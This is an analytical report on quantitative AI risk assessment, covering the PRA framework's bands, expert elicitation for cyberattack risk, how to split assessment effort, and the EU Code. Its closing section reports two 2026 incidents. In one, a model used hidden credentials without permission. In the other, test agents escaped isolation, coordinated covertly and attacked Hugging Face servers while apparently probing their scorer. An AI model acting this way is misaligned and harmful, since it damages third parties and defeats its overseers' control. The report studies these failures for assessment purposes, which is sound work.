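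The framework's documents are inconsistent about the unit of likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to choose a time frame at the start, such as one year or five, and estimate the chance of harm within it. But in the note to their likelihood table, they explain "1 in 10" as a 10% chance per attempt. Teams that read the instructions differently could put the same threat several bands apart, so assessors should state whether each estimate is per attempt or for a set period.

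New tests can also change the estimate of a step directly. If the payments team confirms that the model has the hacking ability, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the total doubles to 0.002. If the tests fail to show the ability, the team can justify a lower figure, but only as far as the testers can argue that they tried hard enough to find it.

### The framework's severity, likelihood and risk levels

Wisakanto and colleagues sort harms into six severity levels. The table gives the minimum for each level in three kinds of harm, with one of their examples.

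| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
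| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living | A third world war |

Two entries look like misprints. At the lower levels, one death corresponds to $10 million or 300 lost jobs. At those rates, level 4 should begin at $400 billion, and level 5 should begin at about a billion lost jobs, not 15,000.

Each threshold for deaths is the previous threshold multiplied by the next Fibonacci number, starting from 21 and with rounding: 21, 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Higher levels therefore cover wider ranges. The most deadly event in level 2 kills about 35 times as many people as the least deadly, while in level 5 the ratio is about 140. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harms from AI can cascade through society and grow very quickly.

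Likelihood has nine bands, numbered from 0 to 8. Band 8 runs from certainty down to 1 in 10, band 7 from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on by factors of ten until band 1 ends at 1 in 100 million. Band 0 is for events rarer than 1 in a trillion, such as someone building a perpetual motion machine. No band covers the range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so a scenario with a chance of 1 in a billion does not fit any band.

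Everyday examples are meant to help assessors choose a band, but some are in the wrong one. Four of a kind in a five-card poker hand (about 1 in 4,200) and a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) are in each other's bands. Three double sixes in a row have a chance of 1 in 46,656 but are listed among events more likely than 1 in 1,000. These mistakes are easy to correct, but an assessor who relies on the examples could misestimate a probability by a factor of ten or more.

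The workbook combines the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood band (lowest chance included) | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 (1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 (1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 (1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
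| 2 (1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 (1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 (rarer than 1 in a trillion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack on card payments would cost $10 billion, which is severity 3. Its likelihood of 1 in 1,000 is on the border between bands 5 and 6, so its risk level is 4 or 5. Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to choose the highest reasonable estimate, which makes the risk level 5.

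### What bands gain and lose

Wisakanto and colleagues object to reporting an exact probability, such as 0.001, without bands. They argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events suggest more precision than anyone has, and that people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another. The payments estimate supports their objection. If each of its three factors could be half or twice the team's figure, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125, so the most the team can say is that it falls in band 5 or 6.

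A rough estimate may be enough for the worst harms. A globally catastrophic scenario gets risk level 8 in either band 5 or band 6, so the team wouldn't need to decide which band was right before acting.

The drawback is that very different risks can share a cell. The cell for severity 3 in band 6 covers both a 1 in 1,000 chance of 700 deaths and an almost 1 in 100 chance of nearly 40,000 deaths. The expected deaths (probability multiplied by deaths) are 0.7 for the first and about 400 for the second, but both get risk level 5.

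Risk matrices can even rank scenarios near a border in the wrong order, an objection associated with Cox (2008). Suppose one accident has a 1 in 900 chance of killing 800 people, and another has a 1 in 1,100 chance of killing 30,000. The expected deaths are about 0.9 for the first and 27 for the second, which is about 30 times higher. But the first falls in band 6 and gets level 5, while the second falls in band 5 and gets level 4.

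Finer bands would reduce such errors but bring back the false precision. It is more practical to record the estimates behind the bands in the workbook and compare them whenever two scenarios are within a level of each other. The matrix is more reliable for separating a level 2 from a level 8 than a level 4 from a level 5.

### Equating deaths, money and social damage

The severity table also contains a value judgement. If one death is as severe as $10 million of damage, then a fraud that takes $10 from each of a million people is as bad as killing someone. Many people would reject that, and those who accept some exchange rate between deaths and money would still argue about the figure.

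Social and political harms are harder to place. The examples for level 4 include the Iraq War and Brexit, and many people in Britain would deny that Brexit was a harm. The entries for social disruption run from large protests to the collapse of civilisation. If the share of people who trust the news fell from 50 to 40 per cent without any unrest, an assessor would find nothing similar in the table and would have to guess the level.

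Rating each kind of harm separately can also make an event that causes several kinds look less severe than it is. Suppose an accident kills 15 people, does $150 million of damage and puts 4,500 people out of work for a year. Each of these harms is severity 1 on its own. At the table's rates, each is equivalent to 15 deaths, so together they are equivalent to 45 deaths, which is severity 2.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that a single figure for a whole system loses important information, so the workbook's report card also groups scenarios under six headings, including economic breakdown, failing infrastructure and damage to public health. Readers can look at just the heading they care most about, which avoids some comparisons between unlike harms, though the levels under each heading still come from the same severity table.

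### Reporting the highest scenario

For each group of aspects, the report card shows the risk level of the worst scenario, and it gives the highest of these levels as the system's maximum. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that an average would dilute the most serious findings. For example, if one scenario has risk level 9 and 49 others have level 1, the average is below 1.2, and a reader could not tell from it that one scenario is catastrophic.

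However, the maximum takes no account of how many scenarios there are. Suppose a team finds fifty independent ways for a system to cause a severe harm, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance in the coming year. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 per cent. Every scenario is at level 5, so the report card shows 5. The combined chance belongs in band 7, which would give level 6. With 200 such scenarios, the chance would be 18 per cent and the level 7, but the report card would still show 5.

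The maximum also depends on how finely a team divides its scenarios. A severe harm with a 1 in 200 chance gets level 5. If the team splits it into ten variants, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, every variant gets level 4, and so does the system. A more thorough team could therefore report a lower risk for the same system.

Adding up the probabilities would correct this only if the scenarios don't overlap. If all fifty begin with the theft of the same password, they may happen together or not at all, and the chance of at least one could be as low as 1 in 1,000. It can't exceed 5 per cent, the simple sum. An assessor who knows little about the overlap can report that range next to the maximum. The workbook already produces most of what this requires, in a matrix that counts the scenarios in each cell. Readers who look only at the headline level won't see the fifty scenarios that the matrix shows.

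### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

The figures for individual steps often have to come from experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that already has access to a large company creates and deploys malware. They used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

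The experts considered five puzzles that take from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. Forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, enter an estimate, discuss it in one of two discussion groups and revise their estimate.

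Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, two of those couldn't attend, and two more left after an hour. The researchers also excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. Their published estimates for the third and fourth puzzles come from only five people. These are the answers for the fourth, which took the fastest team about four hours:

| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
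|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. A company that had convened only one group would have seen close agreement and no sign that other experts disagreed.

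Across all the experts, Murray and colleagues estimate that models at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They acknowledge that some experts felt pushed to give higher answers because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The experts also made different assumptions about the company's defences and about whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time.

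On the PRA framework's scale, all these answers and the 25% baseline fall in band 8, which covers 10% to 100%. Reporting only the band would hide both the experts' disagreement and the whole effect of AI on this step. An assessor should therefore multiply the estimates for the steps first and convert only the final result into a band.

### Nine models of cyberattack

The later study by Murray and colleagues covers whole attacks. It contains nine models of different kinds, each of which gives a yearly loss:

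expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

In a hypothetical example, if 50 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeeded and each success did $500,000 of damage, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20 per cent, the expected loss would more than double, to about $20.7 million. Listing the number of attempts separately helps prevent readers from mistaking the success rate of one attempt for a yearly risk.

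A formula that converts a model's ability directly into risk would be ideal, but none exists, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the method behind the nine models, relies on experts, as the nuclear industry does. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. A computer then draws thousands of values from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

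Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a smaller business, for which each expert could have to give up to 50 estimates with reasons. They answered twice, with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts disagreed most about the more capable systems.

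The researchers filled in all nine models using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different security experts. For the ransomware model, its probabilities were close to the human experts' answers, but it often predicted smaller increases in quantities, and its ranges were narrower. The five simulated experts are likely to share Claude's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way of evaluating such simulated panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

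In seven of the nine risk models, 2025 AI systems increased the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures are also out of date, since Astra and other 2026 systems are much more capable than the 2025 systems on which the figures are based.

This approach gives a decision-maker more detail than the PRA framework. A defender can see whether AI mainly brings in more attackers or makes each attack more likely to succeed. But it measures harm only in money, so it avoids comparing different kinds of harm by leaving most of them out. Its baseline also depends on historical records of cybercrime, and loss-of-control scenarios have no comparable records.

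### When experts disagree

A common complaint about quantitative risk assessment is that experts using different methods get different results. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) makes the same complaint and proposes sampling situations from a precise model of the environment where a machine will operate. That may work for a robot in a warehouse, but nobody has such a model for every place where people use a chatbot.

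Experts can disagree severely even when they judge something in front of them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three expert raters scored AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The raters disagreed most about the highest-stakes items because they held different views of what an AI system should do.

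If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With *r* = 0.27, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.53, and reaching 0.9 would take about 25 raters. These raters were scoring responses, not estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so the figures may not apply to risk estimates. But few risk assessments have 25 experts on each question, and a larger panel only reduces errors that its members don't share.

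*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a much larger panel of 272 experts, who rated AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their ratings. The survey form already contained their previous answers, which saved time but may have made opinions look more settled than they were. The study criticises methods that ask for a single category, because these hide how uncertain an expert is about the outcome. The PRA framework partly avoids this by letting assessors enter several combinations of severity and likelihood for one scenario.

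The framework handles disagreement with a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, compare reasons and answer again. Team members first make independent estimates and, if these differ significantly, examine the assumptions behind them. They don't have to agree, and the final rating is the highest that remains after the discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues intend this rule to prevent underestimates, but it also makes the result depend on team size, so a company could lower its apparent risk by using fewer assessors. If each assessor has an independent 20 per cent chance of ending up one band too high, the final rating will be too high 36 per cent of the time for a team of two and 67 per cent of the time for a team of five.

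Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, but argue that written assumptions still let people see where they disagree and criticise one another's reasoning. The Cybench pilot supports this. Its most useful result was showing that the experts disagreed about whether success on puzzles predicts success in real attacks, a question that researchers can study with controlled trials.

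### Estimating what has never happened

Some philosophers doubt that numbers are appropriate at all. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati distinguish risk, where people can meaningfully assign probabilities, from severe uncertainty, where they can't. Rolling a fair die involves risk in this sense, because everyone knows the possible outcomes and the chance of each. The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee that someone will trick it into writing malware, but it isn't clear how to put a probability on this before many people have used the model.

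Wisakanto and colleagues reply that if assessors refuse to estimate, decision-makers may ignore a danger until it causes harm. For a catastrophe that could kill hundreds of millions of people, they think it is enough to show that the chance is not trivial. Zanotti and colleagues themselves accept probability ranges as a way to express moderate uncertainty, and a likelihood band is such a range. The dispute is therefore about cases where an assessor can't defend even a band. In those cases, it would be more honest to give the severity and report the likelihood as unknown than to choose band 4 because it is in the middle.

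Estimates of rare events are also very hard to check. If a team puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 per year, ten years without one are little evidence that the estimate is right, because ten quiet years would also happen 60 per cent of the time if the true yearly chance were 1 in 20.

It is easier to show that risk estimates are wrong than that they are right. If a team lists fifty independent scenarios at 1 in 1,000 per year and three of them happen in the first year, its estimates are almost certainly too low, since the chance of that would be about 1 in 50,000 if the figures were right. Assessors can also check individual steps in a scenario. For an attack on card payments, they can soon find out whether the model has the necessary hacking ability and how often people get past its safeguards, even though nobody can observe a thousand years of such attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues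 call for such checks and for hindcasting, in which assessors apply a method to past evidence and compare the results with what happened next.

No test of agreement between assessors who use the PRA framework appears to have been published. In 2025, PRA for AI still listed a detailed case study of a foundation model as an upcoming addition to the workbook. The experts who reviewed the framework suggested that assessors complete calibration exercises before they begin. A test of agreement would require fairly few resources. Several teams could rate the same twenty written scenarios, with the same evidence, and record their estimates before any discussion. The scenarios would have to range from trivial to catastrophic, because teams that rated everything a 5 would agree perfectly without distinguishing one risk from another.

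## How should effort be divided between many threats and a few studied in depth?

A team that has found a hundred threat scenarios and has a fixed budget can look briefly at all of them or study a few at length. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth, accepting mediocre answers as long as they address the right questions. An evaluator who spends months testing one dangerous ability has chosen depth instead.

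### Two ways to waste an assessment

Nobody can manage a threat that they have never examined. If a company studies biological misuse for a year and its model then causes harm through a faulty software update, the biology study does not help the people harmed. A rough estimate is also often enough to rank a threat that might kill thousands above one that might stop work at a few firms for a day. PRA for AI argues that large problems extend beyond what assessors can test in a few weeks, so assessing them also requires theory and expert testimony.

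The argument for depth is that a quick look at a hard question can produce a number that nobody should act on. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks and still could not rule out that language models double the odds of success. The security experts who studied a single step of a cyberattack ended up in two groups whose averages differed by 25 percentage points. An assessor who spends an afternoon on either question will know less than these researchers did, but will choose from the same rating bands. That rating can do harm if a company cites it as proof that it considered the threat. Deep studies also find problems that developers can fix. Engineers cannot work out what to change from "risk level 5" alone, but testers who get past a safety filter can show them the exact request that worked.

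Whether to favor breadth or depth depends largely on how well people already know which threats matter. A company that could be certain of its eight worst threats should study those and ignore the rest. If it picked eight out of forty at random, it would have only a one in five chance of including any given severe threat. Real choices are presumably better than random, but it is hard to say by how much. An evaluator who tests only hacking and biology has in effect screened out all the other threats without spending any time on them or recording why.

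### What each method covers and establishes

Wisakanto and colleagues rated nine assessment methods as high, medium or low on nine criteria. The table gives their ratings for coverage of threats to society and for objectivity, meaning how little a method relies on personal judgement. They discussed red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but did not rate it.

| Method | What it examines | What it can establish | Coverage | Objectivity |
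|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark, secret questions | A fixed set of tasks | A score to compare with other models' | Medium | High |
| Safety benchmark, public questions | A fixed set of tasks | The same, unless the model met the answers in training | Medium | Low |
| Model evaluation | A few chosen ways to cause harm | That the model can do something dangerous | Low | Medium |
| Red teaming | Whatever the testers try | That a safeguard can fail, and how | Not rated | Not rated |
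| Narrow audit | One process or rule | Whether the company followed it | Low | Medium |
| Deep audit | One risk, in detail | Whether claims about that risk hold up | Low | Medium |
| Safety case | One system in a stated context | That the system is safe enough there, if every step of the argument holds | Medium | Low |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Many pathways to harm | A rough ranking of risks, with reasons | High | Low |

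No method in the table rates high on both criteria. PRA for AI rates only its own method, probabilistic risk assessment, high on coverage. It also rates that method high on seven of the nine criteria, while the runner-up, the safety case, got three. The criteria are the paper's own too, and three of them reward wide coverage or systematic guidance for achieving it. None concerns cost. PRA for AI explains that the ratings come from expert analysis and that no method excels on every criterion. The high rating for coverage therefore describes what the method is designed to do, and a hurried team could use it and still miss most threats. The low rating for objectivity is more convincing because it counts against the paper's own method.

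The narrower methods have weaknesses besides limited coverage. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise because a model is more capable, so a company can present gains in capability as gains in safety. Auditors inside a company can see its systems but are not independent of it, and outside auditors struggle to get access. Wisakanto and colleagues add that thorough audits of advanced systems are prohibitively expensive, so most audits consider only a few threats.

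A company can use more than one method. A broad assessment can show testers which safeguards matter most, and the test results can then replace some of the guesses in that assessment.

### How a safety case gains strength by narrowing

An assessment can become more rigorous by covering less. In a safety case, for example, a single false claim can undermine the whole argument. Suppose the case for a hospital's purchasing agent depends on ten independent claims, each 98 per cent likely to be true. There is about an 82 per cent chance that all ten are true. If the hospital lets the agent buy only small amounts from three suppliers, the case no longer needs claims about how the agent behaves in the wider market. If four claims remain, the chance that all of them are true rises to about 92 per cent, and the assessor has more time to check each one.

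This gain is real if the purchasing software enforces the limits. If the safety case relies on the assumption that staff will never raise them, the 92 per cent may not apply to the system the hospital is running. Wisakanto and colleagues warn about this kind of convenient narrowing, and a reader can check for it by finding out who or what enforces each limit. If a fifth of the hospital's orders are emergencies that bypass the limits, the safety case contains no evidence about those orders.

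An in-depth safety argument also depends on an earlier, broad search for hazards. Mylius argues that without a systematic search, a safety case can't give high assurance that it covers every significant hazard. Even if all four claims are true, they rule out only the hazards that someone thought to list. He cites Greenblatt's prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases at all, partly because it is difficult to deal with models that scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims. Mylius replies that a systematic search would still improve a company's ordinary risk assessments.

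### A thousand hours and forty threats

Suppose a team has 1,000 hours to examine forty threats, eight of which are severe. It could spend 25 hours on each threat, or it could screen all forty for five hours each and then spend 100 hours on each of the eight that look worst.

If screening detects 90 per cent of severe threats, it misses 0.8 of them on average (8 × 0.1). The 100-hour studies can't correct this, however good they are, because the missed threats never reach them. If the misses are independent, the chance of dismissing at least one severe threat is

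1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

The equal split dismisses nothing, but it may misjudge what it examines. Let *s* be the share of severe threats that screening detects, *d* the share of those that a 100-hour study then judges correctly, and *a* the share that a 25-hour study judges correctly. The staged plan finds more severe threats if

s × d > a.

If *s* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.95, their product is 0.855, so the staged plan correctly identifies about 6.8 of the eight severe threats. The equal split does better only if a 25-hour study is right about more than 85.5 per cent of them. That is plausible when an assessor mainly has to check permissions and settings, but not when the answer requires a laboratory trial.

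False alarms make the staged plan harder to carry out. If screening also flags 10 per cent of the 32 lesser threats, it flags 10.4 threats in total on average, but the plan has room for only eight studies. The team must then shorten each study to about 77 hours or drop some flagged threats, which may include severe ones.

More careful screening may be a better use of the time. If screening each threat for ten hours raised detection to 95 per cent, the average number of missed threats would fall to 0.4. That would leave 75 hours for each of eight studies. The change would be worthwhile if those studies still judged at least 90 per cent of severe threats correctly.

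An average detection rate can hide which threats are being missed. Screening might detect every case of six familiar threats but only 60 per cent of the cases of each of two unfamiliar ones. The average across the eight threats would still be 90 per cent, but every missed case would involve a threat that the team understands least.

### What real assessments take

The invented budget is small compared with real evaluations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code, suggests as guidance that evaluators have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. One person working full time for 20 days on each of the Code's four specified risks would spend 640 hours.

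METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 took ten business days, half as long as the Code suggests. The Code's period includes time to design and debug tests, so an evaluator that already has suitable tests could reasonably finish sooner. A whole hazard analysis can take longer. The STPA trial at Google that Mylius cites took roughly 800 hours for one conventional service, assuming the two part-time engineers spent half their working week on it.

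Computing can be expensive too. If one test for each of forty threats cost as much as ARC Prize's maximum-effort runs of GPT-6 Astra ($17,000 to $26,000), the total would be $680,000 to $1.04 million, excluding staff. Even a rich company may struggle to find enough experts, since only nine of the 43 specialists invited to the study of cyberattack models took part.

At these rates, five hours of screening is usually enough to read existing evidence and reason about it, but not to run anything but the simplest new tests. The team therefore has to choose which threats to study in depth using its weakest evidence.

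### Choosing the depth in advance

The PRA framework offers several depths of assessment, called Assessment Maturity Levels, which range from AML-008 to AML-020 for shallow assessments and from AML-110 to AML-221 for deep ones. At the lower levels, assessors work through broad groups of aspects, such as reasoning or agency. At higher levels, they may cover individual aspects, how those aspects interact and how harm spreads through society. PRA for AI recommends AML-120, done by a team, as a balanced standard assessment.

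The workload depends heavily on the level of detail. If each item took five hours (an invented figure), assessing the taxonomy's ten groups would take 50 hours and assessing its 61 aspects would take 305, excluding any work on interactions.

Assessors must choose the level before they start. Wisakanto and colleagues want them to weigh the system's complexity and potential impact against the time, expertise and data available. The workbook then records the choice in a code, such as "AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T", so readers can tell a quick scan from a deep study. The final "T" shows that a team did the work.

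The danger is that an AI company's budget may determine how deeply it assesses risks. Wisakanto and colleagues compare their approach with the assurance levels used in aviation, where some requirements demand that a catastrophic failure be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Unlike an aircraft maker, which can't choose a weaker requirement because it is short of engineers, an AI company can choose a shallower assessment for that reason.

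A shallow assessment may also fail to show that a deeper one is needed. The coding agent was dangerous because it combined the ability to learn what passes review with the ability to publish its own updates. A team whose protocol omits interactions between abilities could rate each one as harmless and see no reason to continue.

Results from different assessment levels are also hard to compare. The report card shows the worst scenario found, and deeper assessments consider more scenarios, so they will tend to give the same system a higher risk level. A company could make its product look safer by choosing a shallower assessment. To prevent this, a regulator could set the minimum assessment level according to the harm a system might do, and require a deeper assessment whenever a team finds a possible catastrophe whose likelihood it can't estimate.

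A team can also apply STPA first to the few losses it most wants to avoid and extend it to others later, as Mylius notes. This gives useful results early, although whoever ranks the losses is also screening threats.

### The EU's lighter route for similar models

Companies that sign the EU Code must run quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gains new tools. If the results are worrying, the company must broaden or deepen the assessment. The European Commission does not require these quick evaluations to meet its standards for rigorous ones, so a weak quick test can lead a company to skip a rigorous evaluation. The company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but until then its staff may be using a model that has had only quick tests.

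The Code also lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a comparison it makes separately for each systemic risk. A reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the EU published the Code in July 2025. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

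The new model then has to meet three conditions. After identifying the model's risks, the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous. The company has to allow for uncertainty in these comparisons and justify its conclusion to the AI Office.

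Suppose a company wants to release a smaller model that scores 40 on a biology test and 61 on a hacking test, and the reference model scored 41 and 55. If the new model meets the other conditions, it could qualify for biological risk, but probably not for cyber offence. The company could then skip outside evaluation for biology but would still arrange it for hacking. A model that qualifies for every identified risk is also exempt from the usual six-monthly report updates.

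This is a sensible way to save effort, because the company still has to search for new threats and reuses only the deep study of old ones. But any mistake in the reference assessment carries over to every model compared with it, so if its assessors missed a threat, companies may miss it again in each of those models. The older models that qualify by date may never have had a full assessment to reuse.

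The condition about known differences also gives companies a reason to study their new models less, since they will then know of fewer differences. It does not mention affordances either. A model with internet access may be much more dangerous than one with the same scores but no access, although a careful company should notice this when it compares the ways each could cause harm.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time if the model lost its status because of a newly discovered danger, though the company's other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, still apply.

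### What a broad first pass needs

A broad first pass can be rigorous about how it rules threats out, even though it can't assess every threat rigorously. The table separates the requirements in the framework and the Code from further requirements inferred from the screening arithmetic.

| Requirement | What the documents ask for | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Wisakanto and colleagues: evidence and assumptions for each scenario | A reason for each threat dismissed |
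| Stated confidence | Wisakanto and colleagues: a record of uncertainties. European Commission: a safety margin | The probability that each dismissed threat is severe |
| Stopping rule | Wisakanto and colleagues: a written explanation of why the search of each aspect was sufficient | A rule fixed before the search begins |
| Random checks | European Commission: at least five random samples from each relevant model evaluation | Deep studies of some dismissed threats, chosen at random |
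| Independent review | European Commission: outside evaluators, with exceptions | A review of the dismissed threats as well as the findings |

Like the workbook's record of assumptions about a system, written reasons for dismissing a threat let someone reopen the decision when the facts change.

Stating probabilities also lets a team add up many small doubts. If it gives each of 32 dismissed threats a 2.5 per cent chance of being severe, it should expect to have missed 0.8 severe ones.

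A stopping rule keeps a team from ending its search just because it is tired or short of time. For example, the team might keep looking for new threats until 30 in a row prove not to be severe. If 10 per cent of the remaining threats were severe, and the team came across them at random and judged them correctly, it would see such a run only about 4 per cent of the time. But teams tend to think of familiar threats first, so the threats they find later may differ from the earlier ones.

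Deep studies need a stopping rule too. If the first 40 hours of a 100-hour study show that a threat is clearly above the acceptable limit, the remaining 60 will not change the decision to act on it. Stopping two of the eight studies at that point would free 120 hours, enough to screen 24 more threats.

Checking dismissed threats at random mainly tests whether the screening works. Shortening the eight deep studies from 100 hours each to 75 would free 200 hours, enough to examine four of the 32 dismissed threats for 50 hours each. If one of the 32 is severe, the team has only a 12.5 per cent chance of picking it. A regulator can learn more by combining checks across companies. If ten companies each checked four dismissed threats and found none severe, the true share of severe threats among those dismissed could still plausibly be as high as 7 per cent, or about two in every 32. Someone outside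 the team should make the random selection, because the team may prefer the threats it feels surest it was right to dismiss.

Independent review matters because much of a broad assessment is judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results. The European Commission counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A company that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. Finding someone to review the dismissed threats should be easier than finding someone to run a new evaluation. One expert, spending an hour on each threat, could read and challenge the reasons for dismissing all 32 in four days.

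## Did assessments cover the failures that later occurred?

Later events sometimes show whether a team was right to dismiss a threat. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. Assessors had already examined some of these models, so readers can compare what the assessors looked at with what the agents did.

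An assessment can miss a failure because nobody thought of the threat, because assessors listed it but judged it unlikely, or because they trusted a barrier that failed. A wider search for threats helps only in the first case. In the other two, assessors needed a better estimate or a stronger barrier.

### What OpenAI had found out about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI rated all three "High" for hacking, below its top level, "Critical". Sol could find software flaws and build parts of an attack, but in testing it could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself. Irregular, an outside security firm, also found Sol weak at attacking such targets and at coordinating an operation. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded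 that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks if it already had access and someone told it to.

OpenAI had also studied whether Sol oversteps its instructions. It replayed internal coding sessions with the new model and had a monitor grade any misconduct from 0 to 4. Sol took level 3 actions, which a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case it searched hidden files for login credentials and used them, without permission, to restart a job. OpenAI had never seen Sol reach level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. It described the absolute rates as low, and suspected that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings partly explained the increase.

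This assessment was fairly broad. It covered both capabilities and behavior, included outside testers, and recorded mild forms of the failures that occurred in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The day before OpenAI published the card, agents in one of its own tests had already reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them off it. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards, according to its technical report of 26 August. Two models took part. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, similar in scale to Sol, which it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Sol played a smaller part.

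METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, reconstructs how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used a shared software service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

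METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026), had reported that they were looking for answers to their test. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's internal scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

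The system card describes a judge that confirms whether a model used the intended flaw. If OpenAI produced the card's ExploitGym scores with the scorer from the July runs, some of those scores may reflect shortcuts instead of skill.

Defects in ExploitGym contributed to the attack. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The broken tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for a way around the rules, whereas the errors in FrontierMath only distorted its scores.

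### Warnings that did not stop the tests

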